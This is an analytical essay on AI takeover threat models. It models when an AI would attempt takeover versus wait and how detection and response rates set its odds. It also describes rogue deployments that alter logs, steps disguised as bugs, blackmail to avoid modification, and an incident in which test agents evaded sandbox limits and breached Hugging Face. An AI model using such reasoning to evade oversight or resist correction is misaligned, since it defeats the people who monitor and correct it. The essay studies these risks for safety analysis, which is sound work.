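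The scenario's stated aim is to predict accurately, not to recommend anything, but a story is no evidence of how a real committee would vote. It is more useful as an illustration of how much can depend on the response, since both endings begin with the same model and the same suspicions and diverge because of one decision.

In the safer ending, Agent-4 lets the committee cut its copies off from their shared memory. It may be excellent at research but poor at office politics, and the committee might make the decision where Agent-4 can't see it. If this explanation is implausible, the link after tolerance is a concern, because a decision to stop an AI helps only if the AI can't prevent people from carrying it out.

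The decision would also be harder with competitors close behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals, each a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a company that stopped using its best model for two months could expect to lose its lead.

Cotra points out that AI developers have an intense incentive to reach the market slightly before a competitor, but that their customers, the public and governments mostly don't share it. Outsiders could therefore impose a pause that no company would take alone, if they learned of the danger in time and had the power to act.

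### Whether governments would act

Soares's doubts about governments come partly from watching people try to influence them. In early 2021 he advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks. He saw this as a practice run for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing", even after the coronavirus pandemic.

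He considers two reasons to be more hopeful about AI. One is that governments may not need to do anything very large or precise, a view he admits he doesn't really understand. The other is that sensible advisers will gain influence as they become more senior. He has some sympathy with this, but thinks anyone who relies on it must explain why the same people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

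Several commenters thought he was reading too much into one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, offered the only viable counterargument he had heard, which is that a government can do well at one thing and badly at another, even if the first is harder. He suggested that this might leave a 10% hope of sensible government behaviour on AI. Another commenter listed cases where governments had taken sensible or at least strong action, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K bug and the tracking of asteroids. In the last two, they acted before any disaster happened.

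The same commenter suggested that a strong response is more likely if the danger could affect decision-makers personally, the harm is sudden, a plan already exists, and the event makes a good political story. An AI that openly attacked a power grid would meet most of these conditions, but one that tried to copy its weights and was blocked by a firewall would meet almost none. The conditions therefore suggest that governments could respond strongly to an open attack but would ignore most failed steps.

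Soares may have given up on pandemic policy too early. According to one reply, activists outside effective altruism expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform and to fail many times. This is encouraging about governments in general, but less so for AI, because a developer could release many new models in that time.

Even a forceful response might not be directed at the AI. titotal treats the reaction to 11 September as evidence that people take attacks seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the US also overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They imagine that after a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue for building more powerful AI to defend against the next such weapon. Such a response would be expensive and dramatic but could still leave *q* low.

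But if governments tend to use plans that already exist, people can raise *q* by preparing better ones. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is doing this. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that no useful warning would come before a catastrophe, which left little to prepare for, but that assumption now looks weaker.

### A rogue deployment that survives discovery

Cotra also doubts that people would keep detecting failures. In an August 2026 essay, she argued that AI agents could set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies of an AI that run without their developer's knowledge or control. The agents would interfere with the systems meant to find and remove them. Unaware of them, the company would keep supplying computing power and training better models, and the agents would try to recruit each new model. As the company handed more of its work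 to AI, the hidden agents could come to control it. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems.

Discovering an early trace of the attempt might not be enough to stop it. Investigators would rely on logs that the agents could have altered, and perhaps on AI tools that the agents had already compromised. In the formula for *q*, the chance of detection would fall as the attempt went on, because some successful steps would make later failures harder to see.

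Cotra wrote that the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that companies had documented six months before. She also gave a six-month forecast, and some readers wondered how AI could take over so soon. On 30 August she clarified that she expects agents to be able to establish a rogue deployment within about six months, but isn't predicting a takeover by then.

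The best evidence against her view comes from her own organisation, METR, which studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to a Meetup notice for a talk about the project, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have avoided human detection indefinitely. A hidden deployment would also use computing power that the company pays for, and someone might notice the cost, just as Freund found the XZ backdoor because of a much smaller drain on a computer.

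This finding is reassuring about the agents of early 2026. It doesn't contradict Cotra's forecast, which is about more capable agents a year later. A deployment that can't hide indefinitely might still hide long enough to copy itself elsewhere. But her forecast depends on another jump in ability and motivation like the one she saw in July, which might not happen.

Cotra also worries that people will have less evidence to work with next time. The agents in the July attack seemed uninterested in hiding from humans. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they left investigators a long written record of their actions. She expects later agents to pay more attention to the people who might be watching.

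## The case that a capable AI would not risk a step it could lose

An AI that could predict how people would respond to a failed step might avoid steps that could fail. If exposure would end its attempt, it could behave well until it was almost sure to win. On this view, the failed attempts people see come from weaker systems and are weak evidence of what a stronger one would do.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians because their AIs have poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general AI in a sealed-off environment. It behaves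 well, so they release it. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

Nobody in this story sees a failed takeover attempt, because the early accidents are honest mistakes. The AI also has few risky steps to take, since people willingly give it much of what it needs. If people's decisions completed eight steps of a ten-step plan, and the AI had a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the other two, the plan would have about a 90% chance of working.

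Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second. Their claim is close to true by definition if the AI is far enough ahead. It is less clear what an AI would do if it had a reasonable chance of either winning or losing.

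### When trying beats waiting

Suppose an AI values winning at 1 and a fatal failure at 0. Let *W* be the value it places on waiting, which includes any chance of winning later and anything it likes about its present situation. If *W* is 0.3, the AI is indifferent between waiting and a gamble with a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of a fatal failure.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failure is fatal. If a failure isn't fatal, the AI goes back to waiting, which is worth *W*. The value of trying is therefore

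*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*W*

Trying is at least as good as waiting when this is no smaller than *W*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *qW* / (1 − (1 − *q*)*W*)

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which the AI would try.

| Value of waiting | Every failure fatal (*q* = 1) | Half fatal (*q* = 0.5) | One in ten fatal (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 0.05 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| *W* = 0.3 | 30% | 18% | 4% |
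| *W* = 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

Taking a step with a 4% chance of success is less reckless than it may look, because the AI can keep trying with the same odds each time. If only one failure in ten is fatal, it has about a 30% chance of winning before a fatal failure, so repeated attempts are worth about as much as waiting. On average, it would survive about six failures.

The table only partly supports the idea that a capable AI would wait until it was almost sure to win. Even if every failure were fatal, an AI that valued waiting at 0.3 (*W* = 0.3) would attack with a 30% chance of success, and would usually lose. An AI would wait for a 90% chance only if it valued waiting at 0.9. That is plausible if its position is improving quickly and nobody is likely to replace it, but not for every AI that can plan.

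The threshold still causes trouble for the conjunctive argument. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an 11% chance of success if every failure is fatal, and an AI with *W* at 0.3 wouldn't start such a plan. It would wait until its average chance per step reached about 89%, which brings the whole plan up to 30%. So a sceptic can't hold the 80% fixed while insisting that one failure would end everything, because the threat of a fatal failure gives the AI a reason to wait for better odds. (Better odds may never come, of course, in which case the AI never tries.)

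### What waiting is worth to an AI

In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. He compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. In his account, the choice depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

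*W* depends on how the AI values each outcome. Suppose it values victory at 100, its present situation at 30 and being shut down at 0, so that *W* is 0.3. If every failure leads to shutdown, it needs at least a 30% chance of success to justify an attempt. If it instead values shutdown at −100, its present situation is 130 points above the worst outcome on a 200-point scale, so *W* rises to 0.65 and it needs at least a 65% chance.

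Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk mostly skip this calculation, because they assume an AI that could take over so easily, and in so many ways, that it hardly needs to think about failure. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be in that position if progress were very fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, since people would already have many slightly weaker AIs and could use them to improve security and watch the new one.

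If he is right to doubt it, there could be a period when AIs have a chance of taking over but cannot be sure of succeeding. Their actions then would depend on how they expect people to respond.

### How the response changes what an AI tries

Lenient responses lead to more attempts, and earlier ones. Suppose an AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, while *W* stays at 0.3. If every failure is fatal, the AI waits six years before trying. If half are fatal, it waits about three and a half years, and if one in ten is fatal, it tries within the first year. This has some benefit for people, because the early attempts are weak and people can learn from each one. But they have to actually learn from them, and a lenient response may mean that they haven't.

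Severe responses deter open attempts, but they also make it more attractive to take steps whose failure would look innocent. Most steps improve the AI's position without winning outright. Getting access to a second computer network, for example, might raise its chance of taking over from 30% to 40%. If failure is certain to be fatal, the step is worth taking only if it has at least a 75% chance of working. If failure would look like an ordinary bug, so that only one failure in ten is fatal, the threshold falls to about 23%. An AI that gave the step an even chance of working would therefore take it only if failure would look like a bug.

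People also distinguish between failing unnoticed and getting caught. In Carlsmith's example, an employee considers hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. If she failed to get in and nobody noticed, it would do her little harm, but getting caught would be much worse. A heavier sentence gives her a reason not to try, and also a reason to choose a method she could explain away.

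Severity can also backfire by making waiting less attractive. For an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, *W* might be only 0.05, and it would then try with a 5% chance of success even if failure were certain to be fatal. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions laboratory cases in which models tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. This is roughly what we would expect from this reasoning, though the models may only have been role-playing.

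When one AI is caught, others could come to expect that they will be replaced too. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), agrees with titotal that catching one AI could provoke others. Suppose the other AIs had *W* at 0.3 and expected half of all failures to be fatal, so they needed an 18% chance of success to attack. A crackdown then makes every failure fatal, but it also convinces them that they will soon be replaced, which lowers *W* to 0.05 and the chance they need to 5%. The crackdown, though meant to deter them, would make them more willing to attack unless it also took away their chance of success.

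This is a reason to crack down quickly after announcing a crackdown, and perhaps to give AIs an acceptable alternative to rebellion. Carlsmith favours combining limits on what AIs can do with efforts to shape what they want, much as societies prevent crime by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

### Whether an AI can judge its chances

All of this assumes that the AI has a fairly good idea of *p*. Current models often don't, at least on ordinary work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and every model tested was overconfident.

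They also tested something like the choice between trying and waiting by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of the offers. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, and many models were cautious about risk, but the estimates were too high.

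Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one was also overconfident, on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 10.3%. An AI this overconfident about a takeover attempt could require a 60% chance of success before acting and still act when its real chance was about 10%.

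That comparison is probably too harsh on the model. It picked the problems with its highest estimates, which would tend to include the ones it had most overrated. It was also better at ranking problems than at giving accurate estimates for them. A randomly chosen problem that it solved had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that it failed about 71% of the time. An AI that can rank its options can wait for the best one, even if it can't accurately estimate how good that option is.

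Calibration also seems to improve somewhat with capability, though not reliably. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks and found that the gap between predicted and actual success was largest for a small model, at about 40 percentage points, and smallest for the much stronger GLM-5.2, at 13 to 15 points. Barkan and colleagues found such a trend among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. A model might also be able to correct its estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing a set of tasks, when the true figure was 22%, but asking models to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best estimates.

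None of these experiments measured how well an AI can predict what people will do, which matters more in a takeover than whether its code runs. An AI would also have no way to practise a takeover. Sonnet 3.5 became more careful after losing a few dollars, but an AI could not try again after a fatal failure.

So the AIs most like today's would probably misjudge their chances and act too soon, as titotal's simulation of premature attacks assumes. This fits the claim that visible failures come from weaker systems, and it means people may see quite a few such failures before a stronger system arrives.

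### Whether people would learn enough from weaker systems

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Sam Marks, who had argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, "giving us some chances to iterate". Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky never denied that people would learn something from early failures, but doubts that they would learn enough. A third says the disagreement is about how much the lessons from weaker AIs carry over, and that the post doesn't settle it.

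If a capable AI would not risk a step it could lose, a quiet period may only mean that the AIs have become more careful. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would give itself away within a year 40% of the time, a quiet year should lower your estimate to about 38%. If it would do so only 5% of the time, a quiet year should lower your estimate only to about 49%. Good behaviour is always some evidence of safety, but it becomes weaker evidence as models get better at choosing when to misbehave.

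Bostrom suggests that even a failure could be part of an AI's plan. An AI might malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it believe they have learned something and trust the next system more. This is possible in principle, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it, since good behaviour, bad behaviour and malfunction would all be consistent with a hidden plan.

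### Whether AIs would wait together

Waiting also requires long-term goals. Carlsmith notes that an AI has to care about results far enough ahead for there to be time to gain power and use it. He doesn't see a strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the future with no time limit, though some jobs, such as managing a pension, involve planning years ahead. An AI that cares only about the next month has no reason to wait five years for a better opportunity. It would probably have no interest in ruling the world either, but it might still take computing power or money for its current task and get caught.

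An AI that plans far ahead may not mind being replaced if its successor will want the same things. Bostrom's example is an AI that malfunctions on purpose and expects its programmers to give the next system similar goals. Its *W* stays high even though it is about to be shut down. So the argument that an AI facing shutdown will act early works only if the AI cares about its own survival or expects its successor to have different aims.

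Copies of one model are the most likely to share an aim, but Carlsmith points out that even they might not. Each could want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person. A copy whose session was about to end would then have almost nothing to gain by waiting, even if other copies had good prospects.

Copies that agree to wait must also keep waiting. If each of a thousand copies had a 99.9% chance of holding back for the next year, and their lapses were independent, the chance that all of them held back would be only 37%. Copies that reason alike might instead all make the same choice, whether to wait or attack. But waiting on this scale still depends on many things going right, so anyone who doubts that an AI could complete ten steps in a row should have similar doubts that all its copies would wait.

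## How the chance of detection and the strength of the response set the odds

Once an AI has started a takeover attempt, its chance of finishing depends mainly on how often its steps fail and how often a failure ends the attempt. In a simple model, let *p* now be the chance that a single try at one step succeeds. A failed try ends the attempt with probability *q*, and otherwise the AI tries the same step again at the same odds.

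The AI can leave a step in only two ways. On each try it succeeds with probability *p* or fails fatally with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and any other failure puts it back where it was. The chance that it eventually passes the step is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, each try has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of a fatal failure. The AI is ten times as likely to pass as to be stopped, which gives it a 91% chance of passing. For a plan with *n* steps, we raise this to the power *n*. With ten steps, the chance of completing the plan is:

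| Chance that each try succeeds | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 39% | 91% |
| *p* = 0.8 | 11% | 31% | 78% | 98% |

The *q* = 1 column gives the odds under the simple conjunctive argument. As *q* falls, the chance of success for an AI with *p* = 0.5 rises from one in a thousand to nine in ten, even though the AI gets no better at the steps. To keep that AI's chance below 10%, people would need *q* to be at least 26%. For an AI with *p* = 0.8, the chance stays slightly above 10% even at *q* = 1, so people would also have to make the steps harder.

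Retries also make extra steps less effective at stopping the AI. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how many independent attacks it takes before one gets through every defence in a single run. The number grows exponentially with the number of defences. If the AI has even odds at each step, ten more steps make an unbroken run 1,024 times less likely. But if it can retry and *q* is 0.1, ten more steps only reduce its chance of success from 39% to 15%.

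Retrying a failed step helps only if the new attempt could turn out differently. Lohn notes that worms and botnets launch enormous numbers of attacks that typically all fail or all succeed, because they keep using the same technique. If "an 80% chance of success" means that four in five steps are within the AI's ability and the rest are impossible for it, retrying achieves nothing, and the AI's overall chance stays at 11% however lenient people are. Lohn worries that AI could supply the variety that automated attacks have lacked. The table assumes that it does, which favors the AI.

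### The defence is a chain too

If people detect 70% of failures, correctly attribute 60% of those, and respond effectively to half of the ones they attribute, *q* is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. At that *q*, the AI completes ten steps about 15% of the time if *p* is 0.5 and about 60% if *p* is 0.8.

Engineers who protect nuclear plants make the same kind of calculation. In *Advancing Nuclear Security* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues multiply the chance that guards interrupt the attackers by the chance that the guards then defeat them. In training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), the chance of detection is itself the chance that a sensor raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that someone assesses the alarm correctly. Pickrell and colleagues, for example, treat an attack as undetected if guards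 hear the attackers' explosives but mistake the source of the sound, since the guards don't know that the attack has begun.

Because the links multiply, perfecting the weakest one reduces the AI's chance the most. In the example with *p* at 0.8, perfect detection would reduce it from 60% to 49%, while a response that always worked would reduce it to 37%.

Detection may also be easier to improve, because it can have backups. If an intruder has to pass three sensors and each has an independent 50% chance of detecting them, at least one will do so about 88% of the time. A company could similarly combine automated monitors, staff and outside investigators. It is harder to think of a backup for the response if the company's board has decided not to act.

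Nuclear plants can also test their estimates. In a pilot study that Pickrell and colleagues describe, a contractor used software to simulate attacks on a plant in Minnesota, with up to 250 runs of each scenario. The method calls for checking such simulations against live exercises. Its formula also lowers the score to account for the limited number of runs, so even 250 wins out of 250 would score only 96.8%. Nobody has anything like this for a takeover attempt. All the values of *p* and *q* in these calculations, including the 70%, 60% and 50% above, are illustrations.

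### When either side learns

People might learn from each failure and make the next one more dangerous for the AI. Suppose *q* starts at 0.1 and doubles after every failure anywhere in the plan, up to a maximum of 1, so the AI can't survive a fifth failure. If *p* is 0.5, its chance of completing ten steps falls from 39% to about 3%, because it would normally fail about ten times along the way. If *p* is 0.8, its chance falls only from 78% to 56%, because it would normally fail only two or three times.

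This variant is the most encouraging for the sceptic, because even a response that starts weak becomes good enough against all but a very able AI. But it assumes that people learn from every failure, including those they don't detect. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) handles this by tracking both how far the attacker has got and how many incidents the defender has sampled for study. If *q* doubles after only half of the failures that the AI survives, the 3% rises to about 9%.

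The AI may learn as well. Suppose its first try at each step has a 50% chance of success, but after a failure, later tries at that step have a 90% chance. With *q* fixed at 0.1, it completes the plan 57% of the time instead of 39%. If people also learn from every failure, so that *q* doubles each time, the AI's chance of completing the plan is again about 9%. In this example, learning helps people more because their lessons apply to the whole plan, while each of the AI's lessons applies to one step.

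### When a failure costs earlier progress

In the basic model, the AI keeps every step it has completed. An AI that loses access to one computer may still have its money and its other accounts, but it could lose everything in a thorough clean-up.

If every failure sends the AI back to the start of a ten-step plan, it needs ten successes in a row. When each try has a 50% chance of working, one success takes two tries on average. To get two in a row, the AI needs a first success and then one more try, which takes three tries on average. Half the time that last try fails and the AI has to start over, which doubles the average to six. Each further step adds one try and then doubles the total, so three steps take 14 tries on average, four take 30 and ten take 2,046. If the AI kept its progress after each failure, ten steps would take an average of 20 tries.

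The economist Herbert Simon used a similar comparison to explain how complex things evolve. In a passage quoted in *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016), one watchmaker loses all his work on a watch whenever someone interrupts him, while another builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the group he is working on. Simon calculated that, with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first would take about four thousand times as long. According to a set of study questions from MIT, his calculation is off by a factor of two.

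Having to start again after a failure lowers an AI's chance of success much more if each failure might end the attempt than if the AI can try thousands of times unnoticed. With *q* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.5, an AI that starts again after every failure has about a 1% chance of success, compared with 39% if it keeps its progress. With *p* at 0.8, the chance is 55% if it starts again and 78% if it keeps its progress.

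*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models a human attacker in this position. The attack has nine stages, starting with a phishing email and ending with control of equipment on a power grid. At most stages the attacker may advance, stay put or get caught, and if caught must start again. The attacker has about a 4% chance of getting through without being caught, yet "eventually succeeds with high probability" if it can keep launching attacks.

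The two results are compatible, since an attacker with a 4% chance of success per attack needs about 25 attacks on average to succeed. In the model, however, no failure ends the campaign. If each detection had a 10% chance of ending it for good, the attacker would succeed only about 29% of the time. Outkin and colleagues based the detection rates partly on expert opinion and describe them as rough approximations, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

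They also found that making one stage much harder generally does little, because nothing else stops an attacker who gets past it. They suggest adding more points where the attack can fail or lose progress. This fits the arithmetic above, in which losing progress can matter as much as a large change in *q*.

### When nobody knows *q*

So far we have treated *q* as known. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 1, meaning people end the attempt at the first failure, or 0.01, meaning they let almost any failure pass. If *p* is 0.5, the AI's chance of success is 0.1% in the first case and 91% in the second, which averages to about 45%. Putting the average value of *q* into the formula would give under 2%.

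The average is misleading here because the same unknown *q* applies to every failure. In a lenient world, the response is lenient each time, and the AI nearly always wins. If *q* varied at random from one failure to the next, perhaps because it depended on which engineer was on duty, the figure of under 2% would be correct. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether we are uncertain about the luck of each incident or about what governments and AI companies are like.

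Differences in difficulty between steps have the opposite effect. In Lohn's example, an attacker with a 2% chance per try against each of two defences fails 98 times on average before breaking both. If the chances are 1% and 3%, the average rises to 131, because the harder defence adds more failures than the easier one removes. A ten-step plan with eight steps at 95% and two at 20% has an average *p* of 0.8. With *q* at 0.1, the AI completes it 49% of the time, compared with 78% if every step has a *p* of 0.8. A sceptic can therefore make a good case by finding one or two very hard steps.

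Lohn's main result also depends on an average. He considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 tries to break. Each try has a 5% chance of being detected, and an attacker keeps its progress until it is caught, as in our basic model. Lohn finds that the chance that even one attacker gets through undetected is below 5%.

But Lohn reaches this by assuming that every attacker fails the average number of times. With random tries, the number of failures would vary, and some attackers would be lucky and finish early. Each attacker's chance of success would then be about a hundred times higher than he calculated, and the chance that at least one gets through would be about 99%. His broader point still holds, since doubling the number of defences to 30 would reduce that chance to about 0.02%. But when many AIs or many copies might each make an attempt, people have to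 plan for the luckiest one.

### Successful steps and deadlines

People might also notice a step that worked. An engineer could find a new account or an unexplained payment weeks later. If each successful step carries a 5% chance that people catch the AI and end the attempt, its chance of completing the plan is multiplied by 0.95 for each step, or by about 0.6 for ten. With *q* at 0.1, the 39% falls to 23% and the 78% falls to 47%. A sceptic could add to the conjunctive argument that a plan with many steps gives people many chances to discover it, even if nothing goes wrong.

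But such a discovery has to come in time. In one of Outkin and colleagues' simulated campaigns, the attacker reached the final stage and stayed there for at least 200 time steps before anyone noticed. They found that better detection at this stage reduced the attacker's time in control the most, but that defenders who relied on it would have no defence left if it failed. In nuclear security, the critical detection point is the last moment at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Detection after that point doesn't count towards interrupting the attack.

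The AI may also have a deadline, for example because its developer plans to replace it. If it can make only 15 tries and *q* is 0.1, its chance of success falls from 39% to 10% when *p* is 0.5, but only from 78% to 75% when *p* is 0.8. The drop is larger when *p* is 0.5 because the AI then needs 20 tries on average, rather than 12 or 13.

How much an AI can do before a deadline depends on its speed. In another of Lohn's models, each defence only slows the attacker while defenders search for it. If beating each defence takes as long as defenders need, on average, to find an intruder, an attacker has about one chance in 22,000 of getting past ten defences. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defenders don't, its chance rises to 37%. If both speed up equally, each attack's chance of success stays the same, but the attacker can make more attacks in a year.

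Defenders have some control over this race. Lohn points out that they can slow attackers by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data leaves a network, and that attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts. At an AI company, these measures also slow the AI's useful work, so people may be reluctant to accept them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to any argument that splits an event into stages and multiplies their chances. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's figures, Trump had at most a 25% chance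 of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

A low forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. According to the entry, Silver should have estimated the later probabilities by assuming that Trump had already passed the earlier stages, which would have been evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. The entry describes two further errors. People forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

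The first error is easy to make with a takeover plan. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to be very capable, with a 99% chance of success at each step, or mediocre, with a 50% chance. Its chance of passing the first step is about 75%. Raising that to the tenth power gives about 5%, but the correct chance of passing ten steps in a row on the first try is 45%, because each success makes it more likely that the AI is the capable kind. After five successes it almost certainly is, so its chance of passing the sixth step is about 97%.

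Yudkowsky, whom the entry quotes, thinks people should avoid the method. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. He accepts that the errors are real and that it is hard to imagine properly what we would believe after a series of surprises. But multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Businesses do this when they estimate how many people will complete each stage on the way to a purchase, and Kaufman says the results are much better than a single overall guess.

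Kaufman is right about the mathematics, and the retry formula depends on it. His business example is less reassuring about takeover, because a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers. People guessing about an AI takeover tend to choose moderate numbers, and they have no such data to check them against.

The method can also allow for more than one route to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the chance of transformative AI by the chance that it takes over, then by the combined chance of two ways this could end in disaster. Either the AI isn't well aligned, or it is but people can't correct it. If every probability in the formula were 50%, the total would be about 19%, or about 13% without the second route. The simple conjunctive argument leaves out retries in the same way.

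Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argues that trying to look reasonably uncertain pushes the estimate towards one in 2^*n* for *n* stages, or about 1.5% for six. His own guess also fell, from 77% with three stages to 69% with six.

Soares then applies the same method to survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% puts the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares doesn't endorse those numbers, but he thinks anyone who uses a chain of conditions to estimate the chance of catastrophe should compare it with a chain for survival.

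Carlsmith finds the comparison helpful but doubts that survival requires all three conditions, since fewer than 20 years might be enough. He thinks some claims do require several things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The skill is in finding the steps an argument actually has. This seems right, but each side can still split whichever argument it wants to weaken into more steps.

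The defence chain is just as easy to misuse. If we give detection, attribution and response 50% each, *q* is 12.5%, and an AI with *p* at 0.5 completes ten steps about 31% of the time. But we could also split each link in two. Detection requires an alert and someone who reads it, attribution requires good logs and a correct reading of them, and response requires a decision and a plan that works. If we give all six parts 50%, *q* falls below 2% and the AI's chance rises to about 86%, although the defence hasn't changed.

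The links in the defence are also related. A company that notices a blocked transfer probably keeps good logs, which makes correct attribution more likely. We should therefore expect the later links to be more likely to succeed than if we considered them in isolation, as with an AI's later steps. This expectation can be wrong if one cause damages several links at once, for example if the AI has altered the logs.

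Listing too many routes can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that if we slightly overestimate the chance of each of many routes, the sum will be far too high. It adds that people rarely do this sum explicitly and more often just say that the case for something is disjunctive. Someone who says that an AI "can always try again" may be making this mistake, because each retry needs its own realistic probability.

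### Which numbers the three views dispute

People who think a failed step ends the attempt believe *q* is high, at least for open attacks, and expect it to rise after a failure. Those who think a failed step is only a setback believe *q* is low, don't expect it to rise much, and think an AI would keep most of its progress.

The idea that a capable AI wouldn't risk failing is mostly a claim that *p* will be high by the time it acts. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success, the AI has about a 90% chance of taking over even if any failure ends the attempt. That chance rises only to about 99% if one failure in ten ends it. On this view, a better response to failures does little to stop an attempt once it has begun, though it could still affect whether the AI makes one.

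Some of the disagreement comes from beliefs that affect several of these numbers at once. Carlsmith said his estimate was so much lower than Soares's because he was somewhat more optimistic about many things, including how competently society behaves and how well people can correct AI systems, and "this adds up". A competent society would make the steps harder, detect more failures and respond better to them.

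Someone unsure which view is right should therefore calculate the AI's chance of success under each and average the results. For ten steps, we could represent the views by *p* = 0.8 with *q* = 1, *p* = 0.8 with *q* = 0.1, and *p* = 0.99 with *q* = 1. The AI's chances are 11%, 78% and 90%, and weighting the views equally gives an average of about 60%, assuming it makes an attempt.

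## The Hugging Face incident of 2026

Between May and July 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed three times that AI agents were getting around their restrictions. Each time the activity continued or soon started again, and in July agents broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then shut down the model mainly responsible. This is the best-documented case of AI agents carrying on after people had noticed and intervened. The agents were trying to score well on a test, so it wasn't a takeover attempt.

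Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, but OpenAI didn't intend the agents to reach the open internet or talk to each other.

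### Three notices before the breach

The messaging began in training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents a shared login, so they didn't have to break in.

By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents getting internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. OpenAI does not describe any action in response.

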